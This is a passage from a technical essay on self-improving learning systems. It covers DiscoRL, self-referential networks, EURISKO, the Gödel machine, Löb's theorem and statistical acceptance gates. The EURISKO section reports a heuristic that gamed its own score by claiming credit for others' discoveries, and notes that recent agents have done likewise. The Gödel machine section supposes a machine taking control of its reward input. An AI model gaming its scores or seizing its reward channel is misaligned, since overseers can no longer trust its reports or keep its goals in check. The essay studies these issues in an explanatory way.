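3. It works out how a small change to η would have changed the agents' weights, and how that would have changed their reward.
4. It adjusts η in the direction that raises reward across the population, and the agents carry on with the new rule. From time to time, a beginner replaces one of them.

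The third step computes the meta-gradient, which is approximately the average of (∇_η θ)(∇_θ J), where J is the reward. This product multiplies the effect of the rule on an agent's weights by the effect of those weights on reward. For example, suppose raising one number in the meta-network by 0.01 would have raised one of an agent's weights by 0.02, and each unit increase in that weight raises the agent's reward by 5 points. The change to the meta-network would then add 0.1 points of reward through that weight. The full calculation adds up such effects over all the weights.

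The meta-network learned to use the predictions that had no assigned meaning. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary of the *Nature* article, these predictions often spike before large rewards and carry information about how random the agent's future actions will be. The meta-network also discovered a technique that human designers use, in which later predictions set the targets for earlier ones.

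### What the discovered rule beat

Oh and colleagues produced two rules, Disco57 and Disco103. Disco57 came from 57 Atari games. Disco103 came from those games plus ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of tasks in three-dimensional worlds. They tested each rule by freezing it and using it to train new agents from scratch.

Disco57 scored 13.86 on Atari, averaged over the middle half of the results, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. It beat all published hand-designed rules, including MuZero, a strong algorithm that plans ahead with a learned model of the game, and it needed less running time than MuZero. The agents were new, but Disco57 had trained on the same 57 games, so this did not test the rule on unfamiliar games.

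The results in unfamiliar environments are therefore more informative. Disco57 beat the published methods on ProcGen. It also reached third place on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition in NetHack, a complicated dungeon game, without any help tailored to the game. Without having trained on either game, Disco103 reached human level in Crafter, a survival game, and came close to MuZero in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. It was about as good as Disco57 on Atari and better on every other benchmark, which suggests that a wider range of training environments produces a better rule.

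*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) later tested Disco103 on a much smaller scale. The agents had small networks, played for 4 million steps and, in the Atari games, saw the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of the screen. DQN beat Disco103 in four of six games, including LunarLander (188 points to 94) and Breakout (9.2 to 1.6). Disco103 won in Qbert (874 to 409) and narrowly in Seaquest. These results don't conflict with those of Oh and colleagues, who trained large image-reading agents for 200 million steps, but Disco103 is evidently not a better choice at every scale.

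Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, reversed the controls partway through a simple game in which the agent catches falling objects. When DQN and Disco103 stored the same amount of old experience, DQN led by 0.090 on a measure of performance after the reversal. Disco103's apparent lead of 0.516 on the same measure came from a comparison in which the two stored different amounts.

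The rule was also learned in single-agent environments, which leaves open how well it works when teammates are learning too. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) found that a team's score in a short navigation task rose by 1.07, but the Disco103 agent did 0.12 worse than at the start when paired with its original, untrained partner. The partner's learning had hidden this decline. In a cooperative cooking game, however, Disco103 agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners, while agents using a leading hand-designed method scored 3.0.

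### What stays fixed

People specified the meta-gradient procedure that trains the meta-network, and the discovered rule does not affect how that procedure works. People also chose the environments, the goal of a higher game score, the agent's basic design and the form of the loss.

Discovery involves some feedback, because a better rule trains better agents, which probably reach parts of the games that earlier agents never saw. The meta-gradient then has better experience to work with, but it still processes that experience in the same way.

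The rule's weights are also fixed once discovery ends, but its behavior can still change because the meta-network has a hidden state that builds up over an agent's lifetime, much as in RL². Luo tested the effect of this state by resetting it to zero after every update. In the catching game, the intact rule worked with rewards from a thousand times smaller than usual to a thousand times larger, but with the resets it failed when rewards were smaller than usual. Disco103 therefore adapts to each agent's situation, but a new agent starts with an empty state and the same rule weights as the previous agent.

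The choice of environments seems easier to automate. Gaspard trained a new rule from scratch on 16 games whose dynamics and rewards came from random neural networks. Agents learned more with it than with the untrained rule on all 26 test games, ten of which were not used in its training. The new rule lost to DQN on most of the test games. A person still designed the random game generator and the test used to select games.

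The limits people set on a search can be easy to overlook. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) describes a system in which a language model evolves reinforcement learning algorithms by rewriting five components. For DQN, the search could not change how often the agent tries a random action or how often it refreshes the older copy of its network that supplies the targets. Both settings were in fixed code outside the five components, though a designer might expect the model to work on them.

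### The regress

*Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* (Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2022) points out that meta-learning moves the human design work up a level. Researchers no longer have to design the learning algorithm, but they have to design the algorithm that learns it, such as a meta-gradient procedure. They could add another level to improve that procedure, but however many levels they added, they would still have to design the top one.

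GROOVE, a method from *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023), automatically chooses the environments used to train a learned rule, favoring those where the rule falls furthest behind a reference algorithm. People still choose the reference algorithm and the measure used to compare the two.

Extra levels also take a lot of compute, because testing one change at a given level means running everything below it. Discovering Disco57 took 64 hours on 1,024 processor cores. An outer search that compared 100 versions of the discovery process at full scale, one after another on the same hardware, would take about nine months. A search one level higher that compared 100 versions of the outer search would take 73 years. Smaller experiments and gradients would greatly reduce these times, but the compute needed would still multiply with each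 level.

### Networks that change their own weights

Schmidhuber proposed in 1993 that a network needs no separate level for learning to learn if it can change all of its own weights, including the ones that determine how it makes changes. Coding agents called Hyperagents apply a similar idea to ordinary program code.

One difficulty is that a network has far more weights than outputs. A layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 10,000 weights, and its outputs are too few to set each weight separately. But multiplying every number in one list of 100 by every number in another gives 10,000 products, enough to change the whole layer at once. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, built a network on this principle. From each input, its weight matrix W produces an ordinary output, a learning rate λ, and two lists called the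 key k and the query q. Leaving out some rescaling, the network then changes its weights by this rule:

W ← W + λ(Wq − Wk)kᵀ

Wk and Wq are the matrix's current outputs for the key and the query, and the change moves the output for the key toward the output for the query. The weights that produce k, q and λ are part of W, so each change can also affect how the network makes the next one.

The network performed competitively at learning from a few examples and at playing several randomly generated games. But an ordinary outer loop still has to find good starting weights, so the regress remains. Kirsch and Schmidhuber proved that with such an outer loop, self-reference adds nothing to what a network can compute. A large enough recurrent network of the RL² kind can store another network's weights in its hidden state and imitate it step by step. Szegedy raised a similar objection in 2002, that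 kinds of self-modification differ only in efficiency.

### Removing the outer optimizer

Self-reference does make a difference when no outer optimizer sets the starting weights. A recurrent network with frozen weights keeps its random starting weights, while a self-referential network can change them. Kirsch and Schmidhuber therefore began with one random self-referential network. They repeatedly picked a network from a store, strongly favoring those that had earned more reward, let it modify itself while acting for 1,000 steps, and put the result back. No formula specified how the networks should change their weights. Chance events in the task and in the choice of actions made copies of the same network diverge.

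They compared this with hill climbing, which makes random changes to a network's weights and keeps the best results. On a problem with two slot machines, one of which always paid, the self-modifying networks found the right machine after about 40 rounds. Hill climbing did equally well. When the machines swapped places at random moments, the networks learned to switch, provided they received the reward as an input.

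Cartpole, in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright, was harder. The self-modifying networks improved faster than hill climbing and eventually balanced the pole for about 100 steps, which is weak because common algorithms easily reach the usual limit of 500. Kirsch and Schmidhuber took the faster improvement as a sign that selection had favored good ways of self-modifying as well as balancing.

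This may be right, but a simpler explanation could be that the changes a network makes to itself suit Cartpole better than random noise from the first round, and don't get better over time. To tell the two apart, one could apply an early network's way of changing weights and a late network's to the same starting policy, and see which improves it more.

Some parts of the system were still fixed, including the network's architecture and the rule that gave better performers more running time. Kirsch and Schmidhuber left open whether that selection rule is a minimal outer optimizer. It looks like one, although it determines only which networks keep running, not how they change.

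### Where meta-learning ends

On one common view, meta-learning differs from self-improvement in having a fixed outer rule. Yudkowsky's distinction between weak and strong self-improvement suggests the same division, because if the improver is the meta-gradient procedure, then a rule like Disco103 is part of the content it works on. By this criterion, MAML, RL² and DiscoRL are all meta-learning only. But if any fixed outer rule disqualifies a system, nothing built so far would count as self-improving. Kirsch and Schmidhuber's networks have a fixed selection rule, and the Gödel Agent runs on a frozen language model.

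Two surveys of robot learning from October 2026 draw the boundary differently. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* treats meta-learning as a method and recursive self-improvement as a result that a system might achieve with that method or another. Its criterion is "which component changes with the revision history", even if some outer recipe never changes.

The survey's main example is a robot arm that keeps missing a grasp. A learning procedure decides which failed grasps to correct, and an improver revises that procedure. Suppose the improver is a language model that regularly trains, by a fixed recipe, on records of its own earlier repairs. It could pass the test, because it has changed through its own experience and may now write better procedures. If a programmer rewrites the improver every week instead, it changes just as much, but not because of anything the system learned.

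Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, express a similar view in two equations:

x(t+1) = U(x(t), D(t); φ(t))

φ(t+1) = R(φ(t), x(t), D(t))

Here x is what the robot has learned to do, D is its experience in round t, and φ is the improver, the set of procedures by which the robot learns. U applies those procedures, and R revises them. In Yin and colleagues' formula for a self-referential system, the improving rule produces its own successor. Han and colleagues allow R to stay fixed, as long as the system keeps the revised φ and uses it in later learning.

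They describe meta-learning as a boundary case and ask what each method carries forward. MAML keeps a starting point, and a fixed rule does the learning from there. RL² loses its hidden state when the next game begins, so what it gained in one game doesn't help in another. A discovered update rule, by contrast, governs later learning. The highest of their four levels of evidence requires the revised improver to beat the original in a fair test, like the one proposed earlier for the spam-filter tuner.

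Gaspard's experiment came close to this comparison. New agents learned with either the trained rule or its untrained version, on the same budget, and those with the trained rule did better every time. Han and colleagues define the improver to include the update rule, so for them this would be evidence that the improver got better, although a random rule is a weak baseline. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, the update rule belongs to the learning procedure, and the improver is whatever revises it. For DiscoRL that is the meta-gradient procedure, which never changed. The two surveys call for similar experiments but could still classify DiscoRL differently, because they use "improver" for different layers.

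*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* also sets a harder condition that is closer to the idea of a seed AI. The improved improver must help produce its own next version, and that version must beat both its parent and a revision of the same parent that the system made without using what it had learned. The second comparison rules out gains that any revision would have brought. None of the robot studies in the survey has passed this test.

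DiscoRL could not take this test in its present form, because the discovered rule trains agents but does not help revise the meta-gradient procedure. Kirsch and Schmidhuber's networks could, since the same weights choose actions and modify the network, but their experiments compared self-modification with random noise, not with earlier versions of itself.

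## EURISKO: an early program that revised its own rules of thumb

Four decades before Kirsch and Schmidhuber's experiments, Douglas Lenat wrote EURISKO, a program whose rules for making changes could also change one another. The rules were heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but guarantee nothing. Some dealt with numbers or spaceships, and others with heuristics themselves. As Lenat explained in *EURISKO* (1983), the program stored and ran them all in the same way, so it needed no extra level of machinery to revise its own methods.

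### AM, the predecessor

EURISKO grew out of AM, the program Lenat wrote for his 1976 doctoral thesis. AM began with 115 concepts, mostly from set theory, and 243 heuristics, and it made new concepts by altering and combining old ones. *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (Lenat, 1977) reported that AM rediscovered hundreds of familiar ideas in an hour, including the natural numbers and arithmetic.

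AM then ran out of new discoveries. Each discovery drew on roughly two dozen heuristics, and each heuristic contributed to roughly two dozen discoveries, so a few hundred heuristics yielded only a few hundred discoveries. AM had no way to make more heuristics. Lenat thought he could easily fix this by having the program explore heuristics as one more subject, but it took him about six years to get good results.

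### Slots, worth and the agenda

EURISKO kept every concept, including every heuristic, as a record with named slots. One of Lenat's published examples is a heuristic for tests that almost never succeed. In simplified form, its record looks like this:

| Slot | Content |
|---|---|
| If just finished | A task about some test P |
| If truly relevant | P comes out true far less often than most tests |
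| Then add task | Look for more general versions of P |
| Then change worth | Lower P by 10%, raise its generalizations by 20% |
| Good example | "Equal sets" became "sets of the same length" |
| Bad example | "Equal sets" became "sets with the same first element" |
| Worth | 600 |

A concept's Worth was a number from 0 to 1,000 that recorded how useful the concept had been. It rose and fell with experience and helped determine which heuristics the program tried first.

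An agenda, a list of tasks with reasons for doing each, determined what happened next. EURISKO had a separate agenda for each broad topic, such as games or number theory, and worked through it in a loop:

1. It took the top task and checked whether the reasons for it still held. If the task's rating fell below that of the next one, it went back on the list.
2. It collected the heuristics attached to the task's concept, or to more general concepts, and ran those whose conditions held until time ran out.
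3. It recorded the time spent and the concepts created. A failed task usually went back on the agenda, along with new tasks that might help it succeed.

Lenat stored this loop as records too, so that the program could rewrite it. Every attempt to do so introduced bugs, which he attributed to the program's limited knowledge of programming and learning. Its successful changes were to heuristics, slots and occasionally small functions elsewhere in the code.

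LISP, the programming language underneath EURISKO, has two tests of sameness. EQ checks whether two items are the same object in memory, and the slower EQUAL checks whether their contents match. EURISKO worked out from examples that EQ was a special case of EQUAL, then went through its own code replacing one with the other. Most of the replacements were useless or harmful, but a few improved the program.

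### What happened to heuristic H12

Lenat described how EURISKO revised a heuristic called H12, which had often been useful:

1. Another heuristic recommended generalizing anything with a good record, so "generalize H12" went on the agenda.
2. When the task came up, a heuristic found that H12's first, quick test of relevance joined several conditions with AND. It made a copy, H12′, with OR instead, so that any one of the conditions would be enough.
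3. H12′ passed the quick test much more often than H12 but turned out to be truly relevant no more often, and the test took about as long to run.
4. EURISKO deleted H12′ and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One ruled out replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. Another ruled out generalizing the quick test, and another ruled out changing the main connective in any slot.
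5. Most of these were probably too sweeping, so EURISKO followed each only some of the time and kept track of the results. The rule against replacing AND with OR became permanent, as did a variant of the rule about the quick test.

This changed how EURISKO revised heuristics from then on, so it could have led to a second-order gain. Lenat reported no comparison of the heuristics EURISKO wrote with and without the new rules.

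Lenat came closer to such a test in a simulation of biological evolution, in which animals competed and the fittest had mutated offspring. EURISKO learned which mutations went well together, such as a weaker defense in combat and a keener sense of nearby predators. The animals hardly improved with random mutations but improved quickly when heuristics guided the mutations, though he gave no figures. The result suggests that learned heuristics made the search for better animals more effective, but it doesn't show that EURISKO got better at inventing heuristics.

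### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's best-known success came in a tournament of the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of warships, under rules that filled well over a hundred pages. Fleet design decided most battles, so tactics mattered little. A ship had about 50 adjustable features, and a fleet could have up to 100 different ships, so there were far too many combinations to search systematically.

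Lenat added 146 concepts by hand to describe the game and supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO then altered the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and looked for a general rule that would explain the result. If several rules fitted, it designed fleets that followed one rule and broke the others, and tested them in simulated battles. The changes were random at first, but the rules it found soon guided them.

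The game's designers had concluded from their computer model that a fleet of about twenty huge ships would be best, and most players brought something similar. EURISKO's 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire destroyed 15 of its ships and five of the enemy's. After four exchanges, it had 46 ships left and the enemy had one. The fleet won the tournament, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game.

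The organizers changed the rules for 1982, which made many of the old designs illegal or useless. Some of the general heuristics still applied, including one that favored nearly extreme designs over fully extreme ones. EURISKO produced a fleet of mostly fast, unarmored ships and won again. According to LessWrong, the organizers then said they would cancel the contest if Lenat entered a third time.

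Lenat helped EURISKO win. Its runs took 1,300 hours of computing, and after every 12 hours or so he went through the results, removed heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and the program 40%, and thought neither could have won alone. By his account, the program came up with all the innovative designs, while he caught errors that would have wasted a great deal of time. The split is only his impression, but it shows that a person was a substantial part of the evaluator.

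Many of the winning ideas were loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat was content with this because he wanted to win the tournament, which used the same rules as the simulation. He didn't think the designs would be much use to a real navy.

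### A heuristic that took credit for others' work

The program also found loopholes in its own scoring. One of the first heuristics it wrote, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat was excited, but at first could not see why it scored so well. H59 was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a new conjecture of high worth, so it gained worth from discoveries to which it had contributed nothing.

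This appears to be the first recorded case of a self-modifying program gaming its own score, which some recent agents have also done. It was hard to prevent because heuristics could change any of EURISKO's code, including any safeguards written there. Lenat solved this by adding a small layer of code that the rest of the program could not modify. This made the scores more trustworthy, but it also meant that EURISKO could never improve that layer.

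EURISKO wrote another heuristic under which all machine-written heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. That included the heuristic itself, which EURISKO happened to delete among the first. If it had deleted the others first, the program could have lost much of what it had learned.

### Why the discoveries ran out

EURISKO did less well in mathematics. After about 500 hours it had considered a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting. It had also written 11 valuable heuristics, but no powerful ones specific to set theory or number theory. *Lenat's creativity* (1993) records that Lenat eventually judged both AM and EURISKO to have failed as creative discovery systems, despite their achievements.

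*Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1984) offers the main explanation, arguing that AM depended on a lucky match between LISP and mathematics. AM defined each concept by a short LISP program. For example, the program for a set of sets checks that something is a set whose elements are all sets. Replacing "set" with "list" defines another sensible concept. AM was exploring short LISP programs, and in elementary mathematics a small change to a short program often produces something meaningful.

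The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. With 20 choices for each element, there are 3.2 million expressions of five elements and about 10 trillion of ten. If the useful concepts are short, even a search with little guidance will find some of them. As AM's discoveries built on one another, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and blind changes stopped working.

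In early versions of EURISKO, each heuristic had one large block of code for its conditions and another for its actions. Some blocks were more than a page long, and nearly every change broke something. Lenat divided the blocks among dozens of specialized slots, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to three. Changes then produced useful heuristics. But the right slots depend on the subject, so the program also had to invent new ones, about one for every seven heuristics. When it designed computer chips, for example, it divided an overloaded slot for parts into separate slots for gates, wires and other components.

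On this account, a program can keep improving only if its representation adapts to what it discovers. Haase (1987) reached a related conclusion in *Discovery Systems*, that small changes in form must correspond to sensible changes in meaning and that the program must be able to build new concepts from earlier ones. EURISKO could do this with heuristics, but much of the knowledge about each new subject still had to come from Lenat.

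The explanation is plausible, and the improvement after Lenat divided up the code supports it. However, he admitted that his argument was circular, because he had drawn his criteria for a suitable subject from the same experiments he was using them to explain. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in a critique of how Lenat reported his work, found AM's techniques obscure despite its impressive performance. Lenat and Brown replied that the code should have been available, and acknowledged that their code for vague terms such as "not often" contained a good deal of knowledge about elementary mathematics. Some of AM's apparent insight was therefore Lenat's own. In 1987, the computer scientist Tom Dietterich complained that nobody had done the follow-up experiments needed to find out why AM succeeded and failed.

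### Yudkowsky's reading

Yudkowsky wrote in *Recursion, Magic* (2008) that EURISKO "may still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built". Its heuristics could modify the heuristics that modified heuristics, which in his view made it more recursive than human thought or natural selection. But its progress stalled because its improvements did not lead to enough further ones. This did not surprise him, since the program made its changes blindly or by simple rules, without anything like human intelligence to guide them.

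EURISKO counts as strong self-improvement by his earlier definition, because its heuristics were both the improver and part of what it worked on, so it shows that strong self-improvement can stall. His explanation differs from Lenat and Brown's mainly in emphasis. A more intelligent program could have handled longer and messier code, and a better representation lets a less intelligent one make useful changes.

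### The recovered source code

For decades, outsiders could not check any of this because Lenat never published EURISKO's code and later said he had kept no copy. *Let's Reimplement EURISKO* (2009), a forum post, complained that nobody seemed to have reproduced his results, and some commenters doubted that the program had worked as described.

In November 2023, a few months after Lenat's death, a programmer searched for file names given in Lenat's thesis and found his old Stanford files in a public archive, which had kept them behind a password while he was alive. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, by White_Flame, describes the files, which include AM, EURISKO and material related to Traveller. In *EURISKO*, another programmer, seveno4, has published a version that runs almost unchanged on a revived form of Lenat's LISP system.

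The version of EURISKO that Lenat developed at Xerox is probably lost, and a running program does not by itself confirm the tournament story. But researchers can use a running program to do a test that Lenat never reported, comparing the new heuristics EURISKO writes when it starts with heuristics from an earlier run to those it writes without them.

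## The Gödel machine: a program that rewrites itself only after a proof

EURISKO kept heuristics with high scores, and one of them raised its score without contributing anything. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with a stricter rule. The Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how mathematical formulas can refer to themselves. Nobody appears to have built a full version.

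### The parts of the machine

The machine's starting software has two parts that run in parallel. The problem solver interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, even a poor one. The proof searcher looks for a program, *switchprog*, that would rewrite the software, and for a proof that running it would be beneficial.

The proof searcher reasons from axioms, statements it takes as given. A machine that sorts mail might have these:

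| Axioms about | Example |
|---|---|
| Hardware | Each instruction takes one step |
| Initial code | The full text of the starting software |
| Environment | An unsorted message is always waiting |
| Rewards and costs | One point for each correctly sorted message |
| Utility | The goal is the highest expected total of points |
| Mathematics | The usual rules of arithmetic and probability |

The software can contain a complete description of itself without circularity, just as some programs can print their own text.

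The searcher builds proofs from a small set of instructions. One adds an axiom, another applies a rule of logic to earlier lines, and a third records the current contents of memory as a fact. None of them can add an invalid line, so checking a proof is trivial. When the last line has the required form, the machine changes the bit *switchbit* from 0 to 1 and runs switchprog. The new code can replace everything except a few items that belong to the hardware, such as the clock and the incoming data.

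### The target theorem and a toy rewrite

Schmidhuber's usual measure of success is the reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

Here s is the machine's complete state, Env is the state of the environment, r is the reward at each step, and T is the last step. E stands for the expected value, given s and Env. The required last line of the proof, the target theorem, is:

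u(s with switchbit = 1, Env) > u(s with switchbit = 0, Env)

Both sides refer to the same moment, which is slightly in the future because checking and switching take time. In words, rewriting now gives more expected utility than leaving the software alone and continuing to search.

Suppose the mail machine has 1,000,000 steps left and takes 10 steps per message, including the time it spends on proof search. A message counts as spam if it contains a word from a fixed list, so the machine can prove that a sorting program is correct. It considers a program that takes 1,000 steps to load, sorts each message in 5 steps and drops the proof search. The axioms also imply that no program can read a message in fewer than 5 steps, and that no replacement loads in fewer than 1,000. The options are then:

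1. If the machine switches now, it sorts 999,000/5 = 199,800 messages.
2. If it never switches, it sorts 100,000.
3. If it waits k steps and then installs something else, it sorts at most k/10 + (999,000 − k)/5 = 199,800 − k/10.

Switching now is best for every k, so the target theorem holds, and the machine can prove it without knowing what it would have found by waiting. In Schmidhuber's example, the rewrite doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. He suggests it may be easy to prove that this speedup is worth the brief interruption without calculating either utility exactly.

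Without the five-step minimum, proving that the new code is faster than the old would not be enough. This rewrite would end the search, which might be about to find a much faster program. The proof would also have to rule out that possibility or show that it is too unlikely to matter.

### Why one theorem covers every level

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem states that whenever the machine rewrites itself after proving the target theorem, starting that rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. This follows because the target theorem compares switching now with continuing to search, and the utility of continuing already includes the benefit of every rewrite the search would find later. If one of those rewrites made waiting the better choice, the target theorem would be false.

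Schmidhuber assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they do not lead to a contradiction, but the theorem also requires them to be true. If the mail machine's axioms understated the loading time, they could be consistent and still let the machine prove that a harmful rewrite was useful.

Meta-learning faces a regress because improving each outer procedure requires another one above it. The Gödel machine avoids this because switchprog can overwrite the proof searcher too. The utility covers the machine's whole remaining life, and a new searcher affects future reward through the later rewrites it finds, so any proof that it is worth installing must take those rewrites into account. Schmidhuber describes all the meta-levels as "collapsed into one". A proof that a new searcher is worth installing could establish a second-order gain in advance, whereas other systems would need an experiment.

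### What "optimal" leaves out

The theorem does not guarantee any amount of improvement, because it holds even for a machine that never finds a proof and so never rewrites itself.

Some useful rewrites have no proof. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber accepts this limit but argues that people couldn't do much about such cases either. That reply is not very convincing, because engineers often make useful changes they have tested but not proved. Google, for example, adopted AlphaEvolve's faster kernel based on timing measurements.

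But an automatic test cannot avoid all errors. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) define a gate as any program that always reaches a decision on whether to accept an update. They construct an update that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Either decision is wrong, so no gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. Allowing the gate to make random choices doesn't help. The Gödel machine rejects any update it cannot prove is an improvement.

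The time the search takes is a more practical problem. The first proof searcher tests programs that write proofs, and gives longer programs a much smaller share of the time. With 10 possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets a share of about 10⁻²⁰. If that program needs 1,000 steps to write the proof, the search will take about 10²³ steps, or about 3 million years at a billion steps a second. Schmidhuber proved that the search is slower than the fastest proof-writing program only by a constant factor, but in this example the factor is 10²⁰. The machine could reduce it by rewriting the searcher, but only after finding a proof that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber suggested adding helpful theorems as extra axioms, but did not specify which ones.

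The machine also needs axioms about its real environment. Schmidhuber handles uncertainty by including the rules of probability among the axioms, so that the machine can prove statements about expected reward. He also recommends treating the hardware as probabilistic because physical computers make errors. But the machine must still start with assumptions about which environments are likely. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that these assumptions are arbitrary, which makes proofs about the environment no more reliable than statistical calculations. This seems right, although a proof still removes errors in reasoning from the assumptions to the conclusion.

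### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

The toy rewrite was easy to prove partly because the new program did not prove anything itself. A seed AI would aim to build successors that keep improving themselves, and it could not predict all their decisions, especially if they were more intelligent than it was. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls the problem of reasoning about such a successor Vingean reflection.

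Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, found that it runs into a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □φ mean that a formal system can prove the statement φ. Löb's theorem states that if the system proves □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ is true"), it also proves φ. The proof runs as follows:

1. Gödel's method of self-reference provides a statement ψ that is equivalent to □ψ → φ.
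2. If ψ has a proof, then so does □ψ → φ. The system can also confirm that ψ has a proof, which gives a proof of □ψ. Together these give a proof of φ. The system can follow this argument itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
3. By assumption, it also proves □φ → φ, so it proves □ψ → φ.
4. That is equivalent to ψ, so ψ has a proof. The system can therefore prove □ψ, and step 3 then gives φ.

Suppose an agent wants to build a successor that takes an action once it has proved the action will achieve their shared goal. The agent doesn't know which action this will be, so it needs a general guarantee that any action the successor proves will work does work. If both use the same formal system, this guarantee has the form □φ → φ for every possible action. If the agent could prove the guarantee, then by Löb's theorem it could also prove that every action achieves the goal, including ones that would ruin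 it. An agent with true axioms therefore can't prove the guarantee. A successor with a stronger system is no easier to trust, because it can prove everything the agent can and more.

The agent can trust a successor that reasons in a weaker system than its own. But as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* explains, each generation would then reason in a weaker system than the last, which is the opposite of what a self-improving AI needs.

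Löb's theorem, which Schmidhuber did not discuss, also seems to limit the Gödel machine. A faster proof searcher would find good rewrites sooner, but it would also find harmful ones sooner if the axioms allowed a proof that they were useful. To prove that the speedup helps, the machine may need to show that its own proofs are reliable, which it cannot do in general.

Researchers have proposed several ways around the problem. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers a successor that proves theorems but cannot act. In a self-modifying program, this could mean limiting which parts of the code it may rewrite. In the paper's other solution, the agent reasons about which statements it may assert, which behaves differently from reasoning about which statements are provable. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several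 standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and offers two logics that avoid this.

Too much trust causes a different failure, the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent must press a button at some point, but it doesn't matter when. If each day it concludes that tomorrow's version will press the button, it can put off the task forever. A solution has to let the agent rely on its successor without letting every version pass the work to the next.

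Another approach is to give up certainty. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents would approve similar successors. The paper sketches conditions under which agents that maximize expected utility would approve them. This looks like the most promising route for real systems, which are rarely certain about anything.

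### Keeping the goal

The Gödel machine can also rewrite its goal, but only after proving that the new utility function is better according to the present one. Suppose the mail machine considers a function that gives a point for every message, sorted correctly or not. A successor with that goal would have no reason to check for spam, because it would get a perfect score under the new function anyway. The present function counts only correctly sorted messages, so it gives this rewrite a low value.

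The protection depends on the machine using its current utility function to evaluate a rewrite. If it used the successor's function instead, it would adopt the easy goal immediately.

Even with this protection, the machine preserves the goal as its designers wrote it, including any mistakes. If they defined utility as the sum of the numbers arriving at a reward input, the machine might prove that taking control of that input was an improvement. Schmidhuber mentions an environment where the best strategy is to repeat one rewarding action forever. A machine there might delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, because it would no longer need that software.

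An agent has to trust that a successor with the same goal will also reason well enough to achieve it, and Löb's theorem makes that trust hard to justify. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore studied "tiling" agents, which approve successors with similar goals and similar ways of making decisions, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. An agent that can't justify approving its successor may have to refuse useful upgrades, even when the successor has exactly the same goal.

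### Statistical evidence in place of proof

Later systems mostly use tests instead of proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, uses a coding benchmark, as *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) describes. But benchmark scores are noisy. If a system tries 40 changes that make no difference and each has an even chance of scoring slightly higher than the current version, it will accept about 20 of them.

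*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) limits this risk over the system's whole life. The user sets δ, the highest acceptable chance that the system will ever accept a change that is not an improvement. The k-th test may have at most a δ/[k(k+1)] chance of wrongly accepting a change. With δ = 5%, the limits for the first three tests are 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%, and the total never exceeds 5%, however many tests follow.

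One form of the test works like a series of bets. The system starts with one unit of imaginary money and runs the old and new versions on fresh tasks. If it bets half its money on the new version each time, the money grows by half when only the new version succeeds, falls by half when only the old one does, and otherwise stays the same. If the new version is no better on average, the money has at most an α chance of ever reaching 1/α, where α is the share of the error budget for that test. In the first test, the system accepts the change when the money reaches 40, which takes ten wins without a loss. In the tenth test, the money must reach 2,200, which takes 19.

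Wu and colleagues tested their method on a small numerical problem, with 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. When the system accepted any change that did well on eight trial tasks, 76.5% of runs included at least one change that was not an improvement, compared with none when it used the statistical gate. The gate raised the final success rate only from 75.8% to 77.7% and needed about nine times as many evaluations. A simpler gate that allowed a 5% error rate for every test did equally well with fewer evaluations.

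In another experiment, the system chose learning rates for an image classifier. Its first change raised accuracy on held-out images from 65.4% to 77.4%, and the gate accepted it. The second change gained 0.4 points during development. But on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool of images, it won 401 comparisons and lost 405, so the gate rejected it.

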